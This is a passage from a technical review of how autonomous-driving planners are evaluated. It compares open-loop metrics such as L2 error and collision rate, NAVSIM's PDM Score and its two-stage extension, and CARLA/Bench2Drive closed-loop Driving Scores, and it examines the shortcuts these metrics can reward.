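When Li, Yu and colleagues trained BEV-Planner to predict a map as well, its Curb Collision Rate fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, but its L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres. Map prediction reduced collisions in turns from 2.25% to 0.78% but increased them on straight stretches, which make up 87% of the test samples when classified by navigation command. A comparison based only on average L2 error and collision rate would favour the version without map prediction.

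The Curb Collision Rate has weaknesses of its own. A planner that barely moves rarely touches a kerb, so telling VAD-Base that its speed was zero halved its rate. Averages can mislead here too. When VAD-Base had neither ego status nor images, its overall rate stayed at 3.8%. In turns the rate nearly doubled, from 9.1% to 17.6%, but on straight stretches it fell from 3.1% to 1.7% because the blind planner mostly drove straight ahead. (The paper's table seems to have the labels for turns and straight driving swapped; these figures follow its text.)

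### The case for testing on recordings

Li, Yu and colleagues also explain that researchers keep using open-loop tests because the images come from real cameras and the traffic is as varied as the streets where it was recorded. A simulator has to generate both the images and the other drivers' behaviour, and doing either realistically is still an unsolved problem. Real images also rule out computer graphics as the cause of a failure.

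Open-loop tests also take little compute. The planner runs once per sample, and scoring its output takes only arithmetic on six pairs of positions, so a team can compare dozens of design variants on thousands of real scenes.

Much of the criticism of open-loop tests concerns nuScenes and L2 error more than the use of recordings. A recording of a difficult junction can still test whether a planner detects a cyclist. Researchers have therefore kept the recordings and changed the planners, the selection of scenes and the scoring.

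### Separating the scene from the car's motion

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed the planner in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*. One branch of their AdaptiveAD plans from the scene, with ego status removed from its image encoder, and the other plans with ego status included. A third component combines the two plans into a final path. AdaptiveAD had an L2 error of 0.47 metres and a collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.61 metres and 0.28% for a version of VAD that they retrained.

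Turning-nuScenes is a subset of nuScenes made up of turns, where driving straight on fails. On this subset, AdaptiveAD had an error of 0.63 metres and VAD had an error of 0.92 metres. AdaptiveAD's error was 32% lower than VAD's in turns and 24% lower on straight stretches, which fits the claim that AdaptiveAD makes better use of the scene.

The speed test is less favourable to AdaptiveAD. When the reported speed was zero, its error rose from 0.47 to 4.08 metres and VAD's from 0.61 to 5.54, roughly a ninefold increase for both. At an unrealistic 100 metres per second, AdaptiveAD's error was 5.06 metres and VAD's was 14.93. AdaptiveAD still depends heavily on the reported speed, although its error grows by fewer metres than VAD's.

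It is also unclear how much the two branches contribute to the lower L2 error. On their own, the second branch and the fusion step raised the error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres, although they reduced collisions. The later gains came from extra training tasks and from giving the fusion step a summary of the scene. Tang, Feng and colleagues argue that these additions support the separation, but they could also help a planner with one branch. For example, the map-related training task lowered the error of another planner, SparseDrive, from 0.58 to 0.53 metres.

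Selecting turns doesn't fully remove the advantage of ego status either. A planner can extrapolate the turning rate of a car already halfway round a bend, and the navigation command also indicates the turn. Wang, Guo and colleagues select difficult frames more directly, by keeping the 37% in which extrapolating the current turning rate and acceleration misses the human's position by more than two metres. Their planner receives no navigation command, and it receives ego status only through the image encoder. When they replaced a frame's images with those of another scene, the planner's error at three seconds grew by 1.79 metres, so its plans depend on the camera images.

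*GraphWorld* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026) extends the horizon to six seconds, over which a car's current motion is more likely to become a poor guide to its path. *SV-WAM* (2026) uses nuScenes only to test planners trained on NAVSIM. These planners cannot have memorised peculiarities of nuScenes, but they could still score well on both datasets by tending to drive straight.

### Scores based on human preference

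All these variants still compare a plan with the one path the human driver took. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, replaced that path with several rated ones. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as debris on the road or a vehicle cutting in. For a critical moment in each recording, trained raters choose three possible five-second paths and score them from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and deduct two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three paths has to be acceptable.

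The Rater Feedback Score measures how close a plan comes to these paths after three and five seconds. Each rated path has a tolerance zone around it. At three seconds the zone extends up to 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the path, and at five seconds up to 1.8 and 7.2 metres. Both limits shrink at low speeds. A plan inside the zone receives the path's full rating s. Outside it, the rating decays:

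score = s × 0.1<sup>r − 1</sup>

Here r is the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance, measured in the direction where this ratio is larger. A plan at 1.5 times the permitted distance keeps about 32% of the rating, and one at twice the distance keeps 10%. The calculation takes the best result among the three paths, averages over the two times, and applies a minimum of 4.

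Suppose raters gave 10 to braking behind the stopped lorry and 8 to steering safely around it. A planner that steered around it would score 8 despite its large L2 error, while one that drove into the lorry would score 4.

Xu and colleagues found only a mild relation between L2 error and human ratings across 19 submitted planners. WayNet had one of the lowest average L2 errors but a much lower rater score than most others. HMVLM showed the opposite pattern.

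However, the floor of 4 compresses the scale. The six planners that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists the ten best published methods, with scores that include 7.84 and 7.86. Such small gaps could hide a few serious failures.

The evidence that the score measures good driving is also limited. Xu and colleagues made changes that should improve a baseline planner: they trained it on rare scenes, added cameras and sampled several plans. Its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39, but they did not test whether planners with higher scores drive more safely. Ego status may also be informative here, because planners receive the car's past motion and Waymo tells raters to choose a frame in which the car has already begun to respond. If the car is braking, its falling speed may reveal part of the correct response.

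### What an open-loop score permits one to infer

A low L2 error means that a planner's paths lie close to those of the human drivers in the recordings. It is not evidence that the images helped unless the planner also beats one given the same motion data and command but no images. VAD-Base, with an error of 0.37 metres, does not beat the image-free Ego-MLP, with 0.35 metres.

Newer planners do beat blind ones, but the margin depends on which blind planner is used for comparison. Li, Jiang and colleagues report an error of 0.24 metres for a newer planner with ego status in the planning head and 0.28 without it, although that version still receives motion data through its image encoder. AD-MLP, a blind planner that receives past positions, reached 0.29 on a slightly different set of samples. A lead of one to five centimetres is weak evidence of scene understanding. Even a large lead would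 not show that a planner uses the images correctly, since it could be using them to slow at every junction.

A low error also does not show that the planner can drive. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) point out in *Driving on Memory* that AD-MLP fails on Bench2Drive.

A high error may mean that the planner misjudged its speed, missed an obstacle or chose a different but safe manoeuvre, or that it was scored under the stricter convention. A high error is most informative in scenes where only one response was acceptable, such as a sharp bend with no side road.

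Testing the same planner with and without its images supports firmer conclusions. If a lorry blocks the lane and the plan stays the same when the images are blanked, the planner is not using the image of the lorry in that scene. An average over many scenes is harder to interpret. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports a final-position error of 1.408 with black frames, against 1.135 on left turns with normal images, and concludes that vision strongly informs the planner. The increase is about a quarter, though the two figures may cover different samples. VAD-Base's L2 error also rose by about a quarter with blank images, but Li, Yu and colleagues concluded that its planning was largely unaffected. Deciding which interpretation is right for either planner would require knowing whether the error grew in the scenes where the images should have changed the plan.

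## Non-reactive simulation with NAVSIM

NAVSIM uses recorded camera images, as nuScenes does, but its score depends on what would happen if the car drove the plan.

### From camera images to a simulated drive

The scenes come from OpenScene, a 120-hour collection of real driving recorded at two frames per second. The planner uses the recorded images to make a single four-second plan of eight positions and headings, half a second apart. The simulator then interpolates the plan to one position every tenth of a second. At each of these steps, a controller calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow the plan, and a bicycle model, which represents the car with one front and one rear wheel, moves the car. The other road users repeat their recorded motion. If the plan contains a bend too sharp for the car to follow, the simulated car leaves the planned path.

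In NAVSIM, the planner's actions do not affect its later inputs. *MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls NAVSIM a closed-loop benchmark, although it lacks the feedback that defines one. *S2Planner* (2026) more accurately describes NAVSIM as an evaluation under a fixed future.

NAVSIM takes the navigation goal from the map (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024, *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*), whereas the nuScenes command comes from the human driver's future path. The goal is "left" or "right" if the point 20 metres ahead on the route's centre line lies more than two metres to that side.

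### How the PDM Score works

The score for one scene is:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

Each part lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

| Part | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No at-fault collision | 1 if there is none, 0.5 for hitting a static object such as a traffic cone, 0 for hitting a road user |
| DAC | Drivable area compliance | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the road, otherwise 1 |
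| TTC | Time to collision | 0 if the car is ever within 0.9 seconds of hitting something at its current speed and heading, otherwise 1 |
| C | Comfort | 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities stay within limits derived from human driving, otherwise 0 |
| EP | Ego progress | Distance covered along the route, divided by a safe upper bound |

The upper bound for progress comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that knows the map and the true positions of other road users. A collision counts as the ego vehicle's fault if it hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or hits something with its side while in a junction or across two lanes. The score does not change if a recorded car runs into the back of the ego vehicle, which removes the unfair penalty for early braking that affects nuScenes collision rates.

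Suppose the road ahead is clear and PDM-Closed covers 40 metres in four seconds. A cautious plan covers 16 metres but is otherwise faultless, so EP is 0.4 and the score is 1 × 1 × (5 + 2 + 2) / 12 = 0.75. A second plan covers all 40 metres, but one corner of the car crosses the kerb by ten centimetres in a gentle bend. DAC is 0, so the score is 1 × 0 × (5 + 2 + 5) / 12 = 0, even though the plan's L2 error could be tiny.

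A planner that was this cautious in every scene would average 75, the same as one that drove perfectly in three scenes out of four and left the road in the fourth. A car that stood still on an empty road would receive 7/12, or 58 points, so excessive caution never lowers the score by more than 42 points. The planner that slows at every junction would still score 83 at an empty junction if it covered 60% of the possible distance.

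A planner's overall score is the average of its scene scores. *S2Planner* warns against applying the scoring formula to average subscores instead, which would give UniAD about 79 rather than the correct 83.4. The result is too low because failures tend to occur in the same scenes, and multiplying the averages counts some of them twice.

### Removing the easy scenes

Dauner and colleagues discarded scenes that a constant-speed planner could solve and those in which the human driver's path scored below 80. Many of these low human scores came from faulty labels, such as a misplaced box that the human seemed to drive through. The remaining scenes form a training set, navtrain, of about 103,000 samples and a test set, navtest, of about 12,000. The filtering left fewer stationary cars and fast straight drives, and a larger share of turns.

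On the training data, this filtering widened the gap between the constant-speed planner and the human from 12 points to 72. Part of this gap comes from the selection itself, because the designers used the constant-speed planner to choose the scenes. The selection also explains the human's perfect scores for collisions, road keeping and time to collision. Failing any one of these caps a scene's score at 58, which is low enough for the filter to remove every scene in which the human failed.

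### What a planner without images can still score

A blind planner that was not used to choose the scenes gives a fairer test of the shortcut. The *NAVSIM* paper includes one, the Ego Status MLP, a small network that receives only speed, acceleration and the navigation goal. These are its results on navtest, alongside those of planners that use sensors.

| Planner | Sensors | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
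|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | None | 68.0 | 57.8 | 50.0 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Ego Status MLP | None | 93.0 | 77.3 | 83.6 | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| Latent TransFuser | Forward cameras | 97.4 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 79.0 | 83.8 |
| TransFuser | Forward cameras, laser scanners | 97.7 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| UniAD | All cameras | 97.8 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 |
| Human driver | – | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

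On nuScenes, the blind Ego-MLP matched VAD-Base. On NAVSIM, the blind Ego Status MLP scores about 18 points below every planner with sensors, mostly because it leaves the road in 23% of scenes, compared with 7% or 8% for the others. Scoring well without sensors is therefore much harder on NAVSIM, though the Ego Status MLP still closes about three-fifths of the gap between the constant-speed planner's score and the human's.

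Two of its inputs probably explain this. The car's acceleration shows whether the human has already started braking. The navigation goal can indicate bends in the road as well as turns at junctions, because an ordinary bend can move the route more than two metres sideways within 20 metres.

The planners with sensors depend much less on ego status. When Dauner and colleagues trained TransFuser without speed and acceleration, it scored 81.8, compared with 83.3 to 84.4 in three training runs with them. A similar change more than tripled VAD-Base's L2 error on nuScenes. TransFuser can therefore get most of its score from images and the goal, although the version with ego status may use its images differently.

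Latent TransFuser does about as well as UniAD, even though it has no view behind the car. Dauner and colleagues suspect this is because collisions from behind rarely count. A planner that changed lanes without checking for a fast car approaching from behind might lose no points on NAVSIM.

### A second stage with synthesised views

In the original NAVSIM benchmark, the car always starts where the human driver put it. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced NAVSIM v2, which adds a second stage where the car starts from a different position.

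The first stage works as before, except that other vehicles now react to the ego vehicle. They follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule that adjusts a car's speed to the gap ahead. Pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements.

For the second stage, Cao and colleagues prepare new images before any planner is tested. They reconstruct each scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a place as a cloud of small coloured blobs and can render it from new viewpoints. They choose starting positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds. The positions are spaced half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres on either side, and five metres apart along the road. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, they could lie from 12.5 to 72 metres ahead, assuming it brakes or accelerates at up to 4 metres per second squared. The researchers give each position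 a plausible heading and recent motion from a similar human drive. After they remove unsuitable positions, about 12 remain per scene.

The planner makes a fresh four-second plan from every one of these positions, but the results count unequally. Position i receives the weight

w<sub>i</sub> = exp(−d<sub>i</sub>² / 2σ²)

where d<sub>i</sub> is its distance from the point that the planner's own first plan reached, and σ² is 0.1. The second-stage score is the weighted average, and the final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the second.

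With distances in metres, a position at the planned endpoint has weight 1, a position 0.5 m away has weight 0.29, and a position 1 m away has weight less than 0.01. Suppose a planner scores 0.9 in the first stage and 0.9 from the position at its endpoint, but leaves the road and scores 0 from the positions 0.5 m to either side. Its second-stage score is about 0.57 and its final score about 0.51, so the scoring heavily penalises a planner that copes only when it is exactly on course.

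Image quality seems to explain little of the difference between the stages. Cao and colleagues tested Latent TransFuser, which was trained only on real images, on real and rendered versions of the first-stage views. It scored 62.3 on the real images and 61.0 on the rendered ones. On the second-stage views, which are also rendered, it scored 44.2, although it recognised roads and vehicles almost as well as in the rendered first-stage views. The new positions are the most likely cause, but the second stage also takes place four seconds later, so the traffic differs too.

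Cao and colleagues present the second stage as a way to expose causal confusion. It should do this better for steering than for braking. A car that starts a metre off course stays off course if it carries straight on, so a planner that copies the car's past motion fails. But they discard any recent motion that differs from the human's by more than 1 m/s in speed or 1 m/s² in acceleration, so if the human was braking hard for a lorry, the car starts the second stage already braking. A planner that merely continued to brake could pass without using the image of the lorry.

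### The extended score and the forgiveness rule

NAVSIM v2 also uses a longer formula, the extended PDM Score (EPDMS):

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

The *Supplementary Material for Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines the new parts:

- Driving direction compliance (DDC) falls to 0.5 if the car covers at least two metres in an oncoming lane within one second, and to 0 at six metres.
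- Traffic light compliance (TLC) is 0 if any corner of the car enters an area closed by a red light.
- Lane keeping (LK) is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the lane's centre for over two seconds, except in junctions.
- History comfort (HC) applies the comfort limits to the plan joined to the preceding 1.5 seconds of human driving, so a jolt at the handover counts.
- Extended comfort (EC) is 0 if two consecutive plans prescribe very different motion for the time they share.

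Before combining the parts of the score, the scoring code gives the planner 1 on any part where the human driver scored 0, whatever the planner did. In one example, a lorry hid a traffic light that the dataset wrongly recorded as red, so the human seemed to have driven through a red light. In another, the human safely passed a parked car in a narrow turn but came close enough to fail the time-to-collision test.

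Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this rule could hide real failures, because human drivers also make mistakes. The rule is also so broad that if one corner of the human's car clipped a kerb, a planner that drove along the pavement would receive full marks for road keeping.

The rule has also made published scores hard to compare. *CausalDrive* (2026) reports that the original code left it out when calculating the total. The human driver scores 90.3 on navtest in *SimWAM* (2026) but 97.9 in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026), which uses the corrected code. The human's progress subscore also differs, at 87.4 and 97.8, but this accounts for only about three of the 7.6 points. Both totals come from single-stage evaluation, a use of the extended score that Cao and colleagues discourage. They want researchers to use their two-stage test set,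 navhard, which has 450 real scenes and 5,462 synthesised ones.

### What neither version tests

Neither version tests how real drivers react to the ego vehicle. The vehicles in NAVSIM v2 respond to it, but they all follow the same rule and stay on the centre lines of their lanes. A planner that relies on other drivers to give way could therefore score well in NAVSIM v2 but drive badly around impatient humans.

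NAVSIM also leaves recovery from accumulated error mostly untested. Even the second stage of NAVSIM v2 requires only one correction, starting within two metres of the human driver's path and after recent motion that resembles human driving. The simulation is too short to reveal weaving that gradually widens over half a minute.

Neither version covers long routes. The two stages together last eight seconds, which is too short to test whether a planner gets stuck behind a parked van or misses a turn two streets away. But the two-stage test requires only about 13 runs of the planner per scene, compared with 80 for eight seconds of closed-loop simulation. Cao and colleagues also found that two-stage scores track closed-loop scores more closely than single-stage scores do.

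### Scores in 2026

The planner in *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the highest scores as of late 2026 and was trained without human demonstrations. A model first learned to drive among copies of itself in a simple simulator, and the camera-based planner then learned to reproduce its behaviour. The table compares this planner with DriveZero-Scale, also trained without demonstrations, and with *CodeWAM*, a planner published in November 2026.

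| Planner | navtest PDMS | navhard, first stage | navhard, second stage | navhard EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 94.8 | – | – | – |
| PDM-Closed (knows true positions) | 89.1 | – | – | 56.6 |
| CodeWAM | 93.6 | – | – | 50.6 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 95.3 | 82.3 | 69.1 | 57.1 |
| TerraTransfer++ | 95.5 | 89.1 | 66.5 | 59.4 |

The top two planners outscore the human on navtest, but this does not make them safer drivers. TerraTransfer++ beats the human by covering more ground, with smaller safety margins. Its time-to-collision subscore is 92.2, which means it came too close to something in about 8% of scenes. Those failures account for at least 3.25 of the 4.5 points it lost, so its progress subscore must be at least about 97, against 87.5 for the human.

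Its training also favoured plans that did well on collisions, time to collision and progress, which are three of the five parts of the PDM Score. The winner of the 2024 NAVSIM competition had already learned to predict the subscores and used those predictions to choose its plans. High scores may therefore partly reflect training towards the scoring rule. The 0.2-point lead over DriveZero-Scale also means little, since TransFuser's score varied by about half a point between training runs.

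Several parts of the score have saturated. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) compares eight planners, all of which score at least 99.9 for comfort. The constant-speed planner scores 100, so comfort no longer separates good planners from bad ones. The eight planners' collision subscores range only from 97.8 to 99.5. Traffic light compliance is even less informative, because the constant-speed planner scores 99.3 on the first stage of navhard even though it cannot see traffic lights.

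The second stage of navhard leaves much more room for improvement. DriveZero-Scale scores higher there than TerraTransfer++, although its total score is lower, and it leaves the road less than half as often. Most planners score lowest on lane keeping. On the March 2026 leaderboard, camera-based planners scored between 45 and 60 on lane keeping in the second stage, compared with 94 to 96 in the first.

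## Closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop test, a planner has to keep driving from wherever its earlier plans have put the car, whereas NAVSIM covers at most a few seconds of the results of its driving.

### One turn of the loop

At each step of a CARLA test, the planner turns the rendered camera images into a path, which a controller follows. This is usually a PID controller, which responds to the current error, the sum of past errors and how fast the error is changing. CARLA then moves the car and the other road users. The cycle repeats until the car reaches its goal, gets stuck or runs out of time.

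A closed-loop score measures the planner and controller together, along with any safety checks between them. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) presents a method that improves driving without changing the trained planner. It refines the planner's paths, tests whether they are feasible and intervenes while the car follows them. Guan and colleagues argue that a new planner design is hard to judge unless its developers also report the controller, the safety checks and the recovery mechanism.

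### How small errors accumulate

Unlike an error in most machine learning tasks, a planner's mistake changes its later inputs, because it moves the car. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the performance gap between an imitator and the expert can therefore grow with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose a planner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the expert also visited. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, it would make Tε of them on average in T steps. But a mistake may take the car somewhere the expert never went, where the planner has learned nothing useful and, in the worst case, gets every later step wrong. A first mistake at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps, and adding up the expected losses gives roughly T²ε/2, which is within the general bound of T²ε.

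With ε = 0.001 and ten decisions per second, the expected number of wrong steps is:

| | 10 seconds (100 steps) | 20 seconds (200 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have no consequences | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Planner recovers after five wrong steps | about 0.5 | about 1.0 |
| Planner never recovers | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| Upper bound, T²ε | 10 | 40 |

An open-loop test measures only ε, which is the same in every row. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the number of wrong steps for a planner that recovers, but nearly quadruples it for one that doesn't.

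To limit this growth, Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds of driving, in which control passes gradually from the expert to the learner. They tested this on a racing video game and Mario Bros. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of such closed-loop training, notes that it is much harder for end-to-end planners because they need camera images rendered for every new position. An easier method is to push the expert's car off course while recording, then train only on the expert's corrections.

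### The stopped car that stays stopped

Closed-loop driving also exposes a shortcut that is almost invisible in recordings. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, called it the inertia problem. Their planner received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and learned from an automated expert in a single CARLA town. When the expert's car was stopped, for example at a red light, it nearly always stayed stopped the next moment, so the planner learned to apply no throttle at zero speed. The red light is the confounder because it causes both the low speed and the expert's decision to wait.

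If the expert waits at a light for 30 seconds in a recording with ten frames per second, a planner that never moves off is wrong in only one of the 300 frames. In closed-loop simulation, missing that start leaves the car's speed at zero, so the planner receives the same misleading input again and repeats the mistake until time runs out.

Codevilla and colleagues counted a failure as inertia if the car did not try to use the throttle for at least eight seconds before the time limit. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data. The table compares planners trained on 10 and 100 hours of driving, tested in towns without traffic. Timeouts include cars that stopped permanently.

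| Test conditions | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Timeouts, 10 h | Timeouts, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New weather | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| New town | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town and new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

The extra data made performance worse only when the town and the weather were both new. One possible reason is that the planner relied more on its speed reading when the images were unfamiliar. Better compliance with traffic lights is unlikely to explain the stops, because the share of lights that the planner crossed on red rose from 64% to 78% in the same conditions. The evidence for the researchers' diagnosis is indirect, because they did not test whether a stuck car would move off if given a false speed reading.

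Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained the image network to predict the car's speed, which encouraged it to learn visual cues such as free road and the state of traffic lights. In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% without traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck.

*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out a trade-off between inertia and collisions. A planner that uses more throttle gets stuck less often but drives faster and hits other cars more often. A lower inertia rate is therefore good evidence of improvement only if the collision rate has not risen.

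### Bench2Drive and the Driving Score

Earlier CARLA benchmarks mostly used longer routes than Bench2Drive, which has five 150-metre routes for each of 44 scenario types. According to *PlanT 2.0* (2025), the simulator's 20 official validation routes average 12.4 kilometres, and the 36 routes of another benchmark, Longest6 v2, average 1.5 kilometres. *BLUE* (2026) says Bench2Drive also groups its scenarios into five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. Researchers can therefore see which situations a planner fails in.

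The Driving Score averages over the n routes:

DS = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> RC<sub>i</sub> × Π<sub>j</sub> p<sub>ij</sub>

RC<sub>i</sub> is the percentage of route i that the car completed, and p<sub>ij</sub> is the penalty factor for the car's j-th infraction on that route. Wang, Jiang and colleagues give factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light.

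Suppose a car runs a red light, later hits a parked van, and gets stuck after 120 of 150 metres. Its score for the route is 80 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 33.6. If it had finished the route, it would have scored 42. A car that drove 63 metres without an infraction and then stopped for good would also score 42. All three count as failures in the Success Rate.

Because the penalties multiply, the score depends heavily on route length. Suppose a planner hits another vehicle at random, once per kilometre on average, but always finishes the route. It would score about 94 on 150-metre routes and less than 1 on 12.4-kilometre routes. Short routes make scores more stable and easier to interpret, but a planner can score highly on them and still crash often on a longer trip.

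The best planners now have Driving Scores close to 90. SparseDriveV2, for example, scores 89.15, with a Success Rate of 70%. Since each successful route scores 100, the remaining 30% must average about 64, roughly the score for completing a route with one collision or after running one red light. A planner can therefore average near 90 while making a serious error on nearly a third of the routes.

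### One planner, two Driving Scores

*Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a Driving Score of 65.89 for its planner in one table and 73.86 in another because the tables follow different protocols. Under the CARLA v2 protocol, each infraction for driving too slowly multiplies the route's score by 0.70. The Bench2Drive protocol leaves these infractions out of the Driving Score, reports speed relative to other traffic as a separate Efficiency figure, and allows more time. A car that completes a route and whose only fault is one spell of slow driving scores 70 under CARLA v2 and 100 under Bench2Drive.

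| Planner | DS, CARLA v2 protocol | DS, Bench2Drive protocol | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 | 157.94 |
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 | 129.21 |
| DriveAdapter | 42.91 | 64.22 | 70.22 |
| Hydra-MDP | 52.80 | 59.95 | 186.83 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 | 197.76 |

The choice of protocol changes the ranking. Under the Bench2Drive protocol, DriveAdapter, the slowest planner in the table, gains 21 points and moves above Hydra-MDP, and UniAD moves above VAD. Anyone who compares scores across the two protocols could mistake a change of rules for an improvement in driving.

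### Design choices that open-loop scores miss

*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether design choices common in open-loop research also improve closed-loop driving, by varying a planner's design and running each version on Bench2Drive.

Holtz and colleagues' planner combines images from six cameras into a top-down grid of 100 × 100 cells, and its planning module can use information from any cell. Open-loop designs tend to favour a fine grid because it helps to locate objects precisely. Holtz and colleagues hid the cells on the far left and right, and merged the rest into blocks. The table includes the L1 error, an open-loop measure of the distance between the planned positions and the expert's.

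| Grid available to the planning module | DS | SR (%) | L1 error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid, 100 × 100 | 66.86 | 36.36 | 1.45 |
| Sides hidden during testing only | 71.79 | 41.37 | 1.45 |
| Sides hidden during training and testing | 72.40 | 41.97 | 1.53 |
| Sides hidden, 4 × 4 cells merged | 82.62 | 57.43 | 1.43 |
| Sides hidden, 5 × 5 cells merged | 66.44 | 40.91 | 1.73 |

Merging cells in four-by-four blocks raised the Success Rate by 21 points compared with the full grid but lowered the L1 error by only two centimetres. A developer looking only at this open-loop error would have had little reason to choose the planner that drove better. Larger blocks discarded too much detail and worsened both measures.

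Holtz and colleagues suspect that the planner with the full grid had memorised landmarks. Their plots of the weight it gave each cell show sharp peaks in distant, irrelevant places. Such plots are weak evidence, because a cell can receive weight without affecting the plan. The second row of the table is stronger evidence. That planner was not retrained, so hiding the sides improved its driving by removing information it had been using badly. The further gain from merging cells could also have a simpler explanation, such as a smaller input being easier to learn from.

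The same change had a much smaller effect on NAVSIM. After the researchers adapted their planner and trained it on real recordings, using the unmerged grid lowered its PDM Score from 86.6 to 85.6.

The same study also compared two ways of expressing a plan. Most open-loop planners output a trajectory, which is a series of positions at fixed times. Leading CARLA planners output a path, with points at fixed distances, and a separate speed. If a car is about to wait for three seconds before turning, every point of its trajectory lies in the same place, so the trajectory doesn't show the turn, while the path still shows where to steer. For a planner that outputs a single best guess, switching to a path and speed reduced the rate of collisions with fixed objects and lane departures from 0.185 to 0.055 per route.

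The third comparison tested diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one of several plausible plans. A planner that outputs a single best guess may average "go" and "wait" into creeping forward, whereas diffusion can choose one of them. Diffusion comes mainly from open-loop research, but it also helped in closed loop. Among planners that output trajectories, it reduced collisions with road users and violations of lights and stop signs from 0.505 to 0.391 per route. A diffusion planner that output a path and speed had the highest Success Rate, 59.4%, though the single-guess planner with the same output was only two points behind.

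Hydra-NeXt is another design that improves driving without lowering open-loop error. It adds direct predictions of steering, throttle and braking to Hydra-MDP, which let the car react faster when another vehicle cuts in. It drives much better than Hydra-MDP under both protocols, even though its L2 error is higher, at 0.92 metres against 0.82.

Comparisons between separately developed planners are harder to interpret. The smaller version of BevAD, Holtz and colleagues' final planner, beats UniAD by 39 points in Success Rate, a gain they credit to its design. But the two planners also learned from different automated experts, and *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) found that an expert's driving style significantly affects how well the planners that imitate it drive. The comparisons within one design avoid this problem.

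### Familiar streets and familiar vehicles

Closed-loop driving exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails somewhere on the test routes. On CARLA benchmarks, many shortcuts still work because the training and test routes share towns, scenario scripts and 3D models. A planner could learn to brake beside a particular building because a lorry always blocks the road there. If a test route used the same spot, the planner would stop in time and pass the test.

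*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes Bench2Drive as closer to a training benchmark than to a test of driving in unfamiliar places, because planners see the test towns during training. It makes this criticism even though its own planner scored 86.97 on the benchmark. The paper compares this to a taxi service that operates only within a mapped area. Knowing the streets is useful for such a service, but it doesn't show that the planner would brake for a lorry elsewhere.

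There is some direct evidence that planners learn the appearance of individual vehicles. Codevilla and colleagues noticed that their planner reacted better to a vehicle when its model and colour were more common in the training data. A planner that had learned to avoid obstacles in general would not need to have seen a vehicle's model or colour before.

More training data can make this problem harder to detect. Holtz and colleagues wrote a program that generates new routes in all of CARLA's towns, and added 8,000 of them to their training set. BevAD's Success Rate rose from 55.3% to 72.7%, and it learned to give way to an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. The program varied the starting points and the distances between vehicles to discourage shortcuts based on place or distance. But the new routes also covered the test towns more densely, so the gain could reflect better driving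 skills, greater familiarity with the streets, or both. Fail2Drive, a newer CARLA benchmark that pairs ordinary routes with altered versions, is designed to separate these explanations.

Even the improved BevAD seems to have kept some shortcuts. It ran a red light in 19% of its failed drives. In one case, it stopped while pedestrians crossed, then drove through the red light once they had gone. It may have learned to wait for the pedestrians rather than the light, though one drive is not enough to establish that.

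Errors in the training data can also introduce shortcuts. Holtz and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's recordings lack labels for parked vehicles in all but two towns. A planner that learns object detection from these labels might learn to overlook some stationary vehicles, which would be dangerous if a lorry had stopped in its lane.

A planner may also succeed in CARLA because the computer-generated streets are visually simpler than real ones.

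### Simulators rebuilt from real recordings

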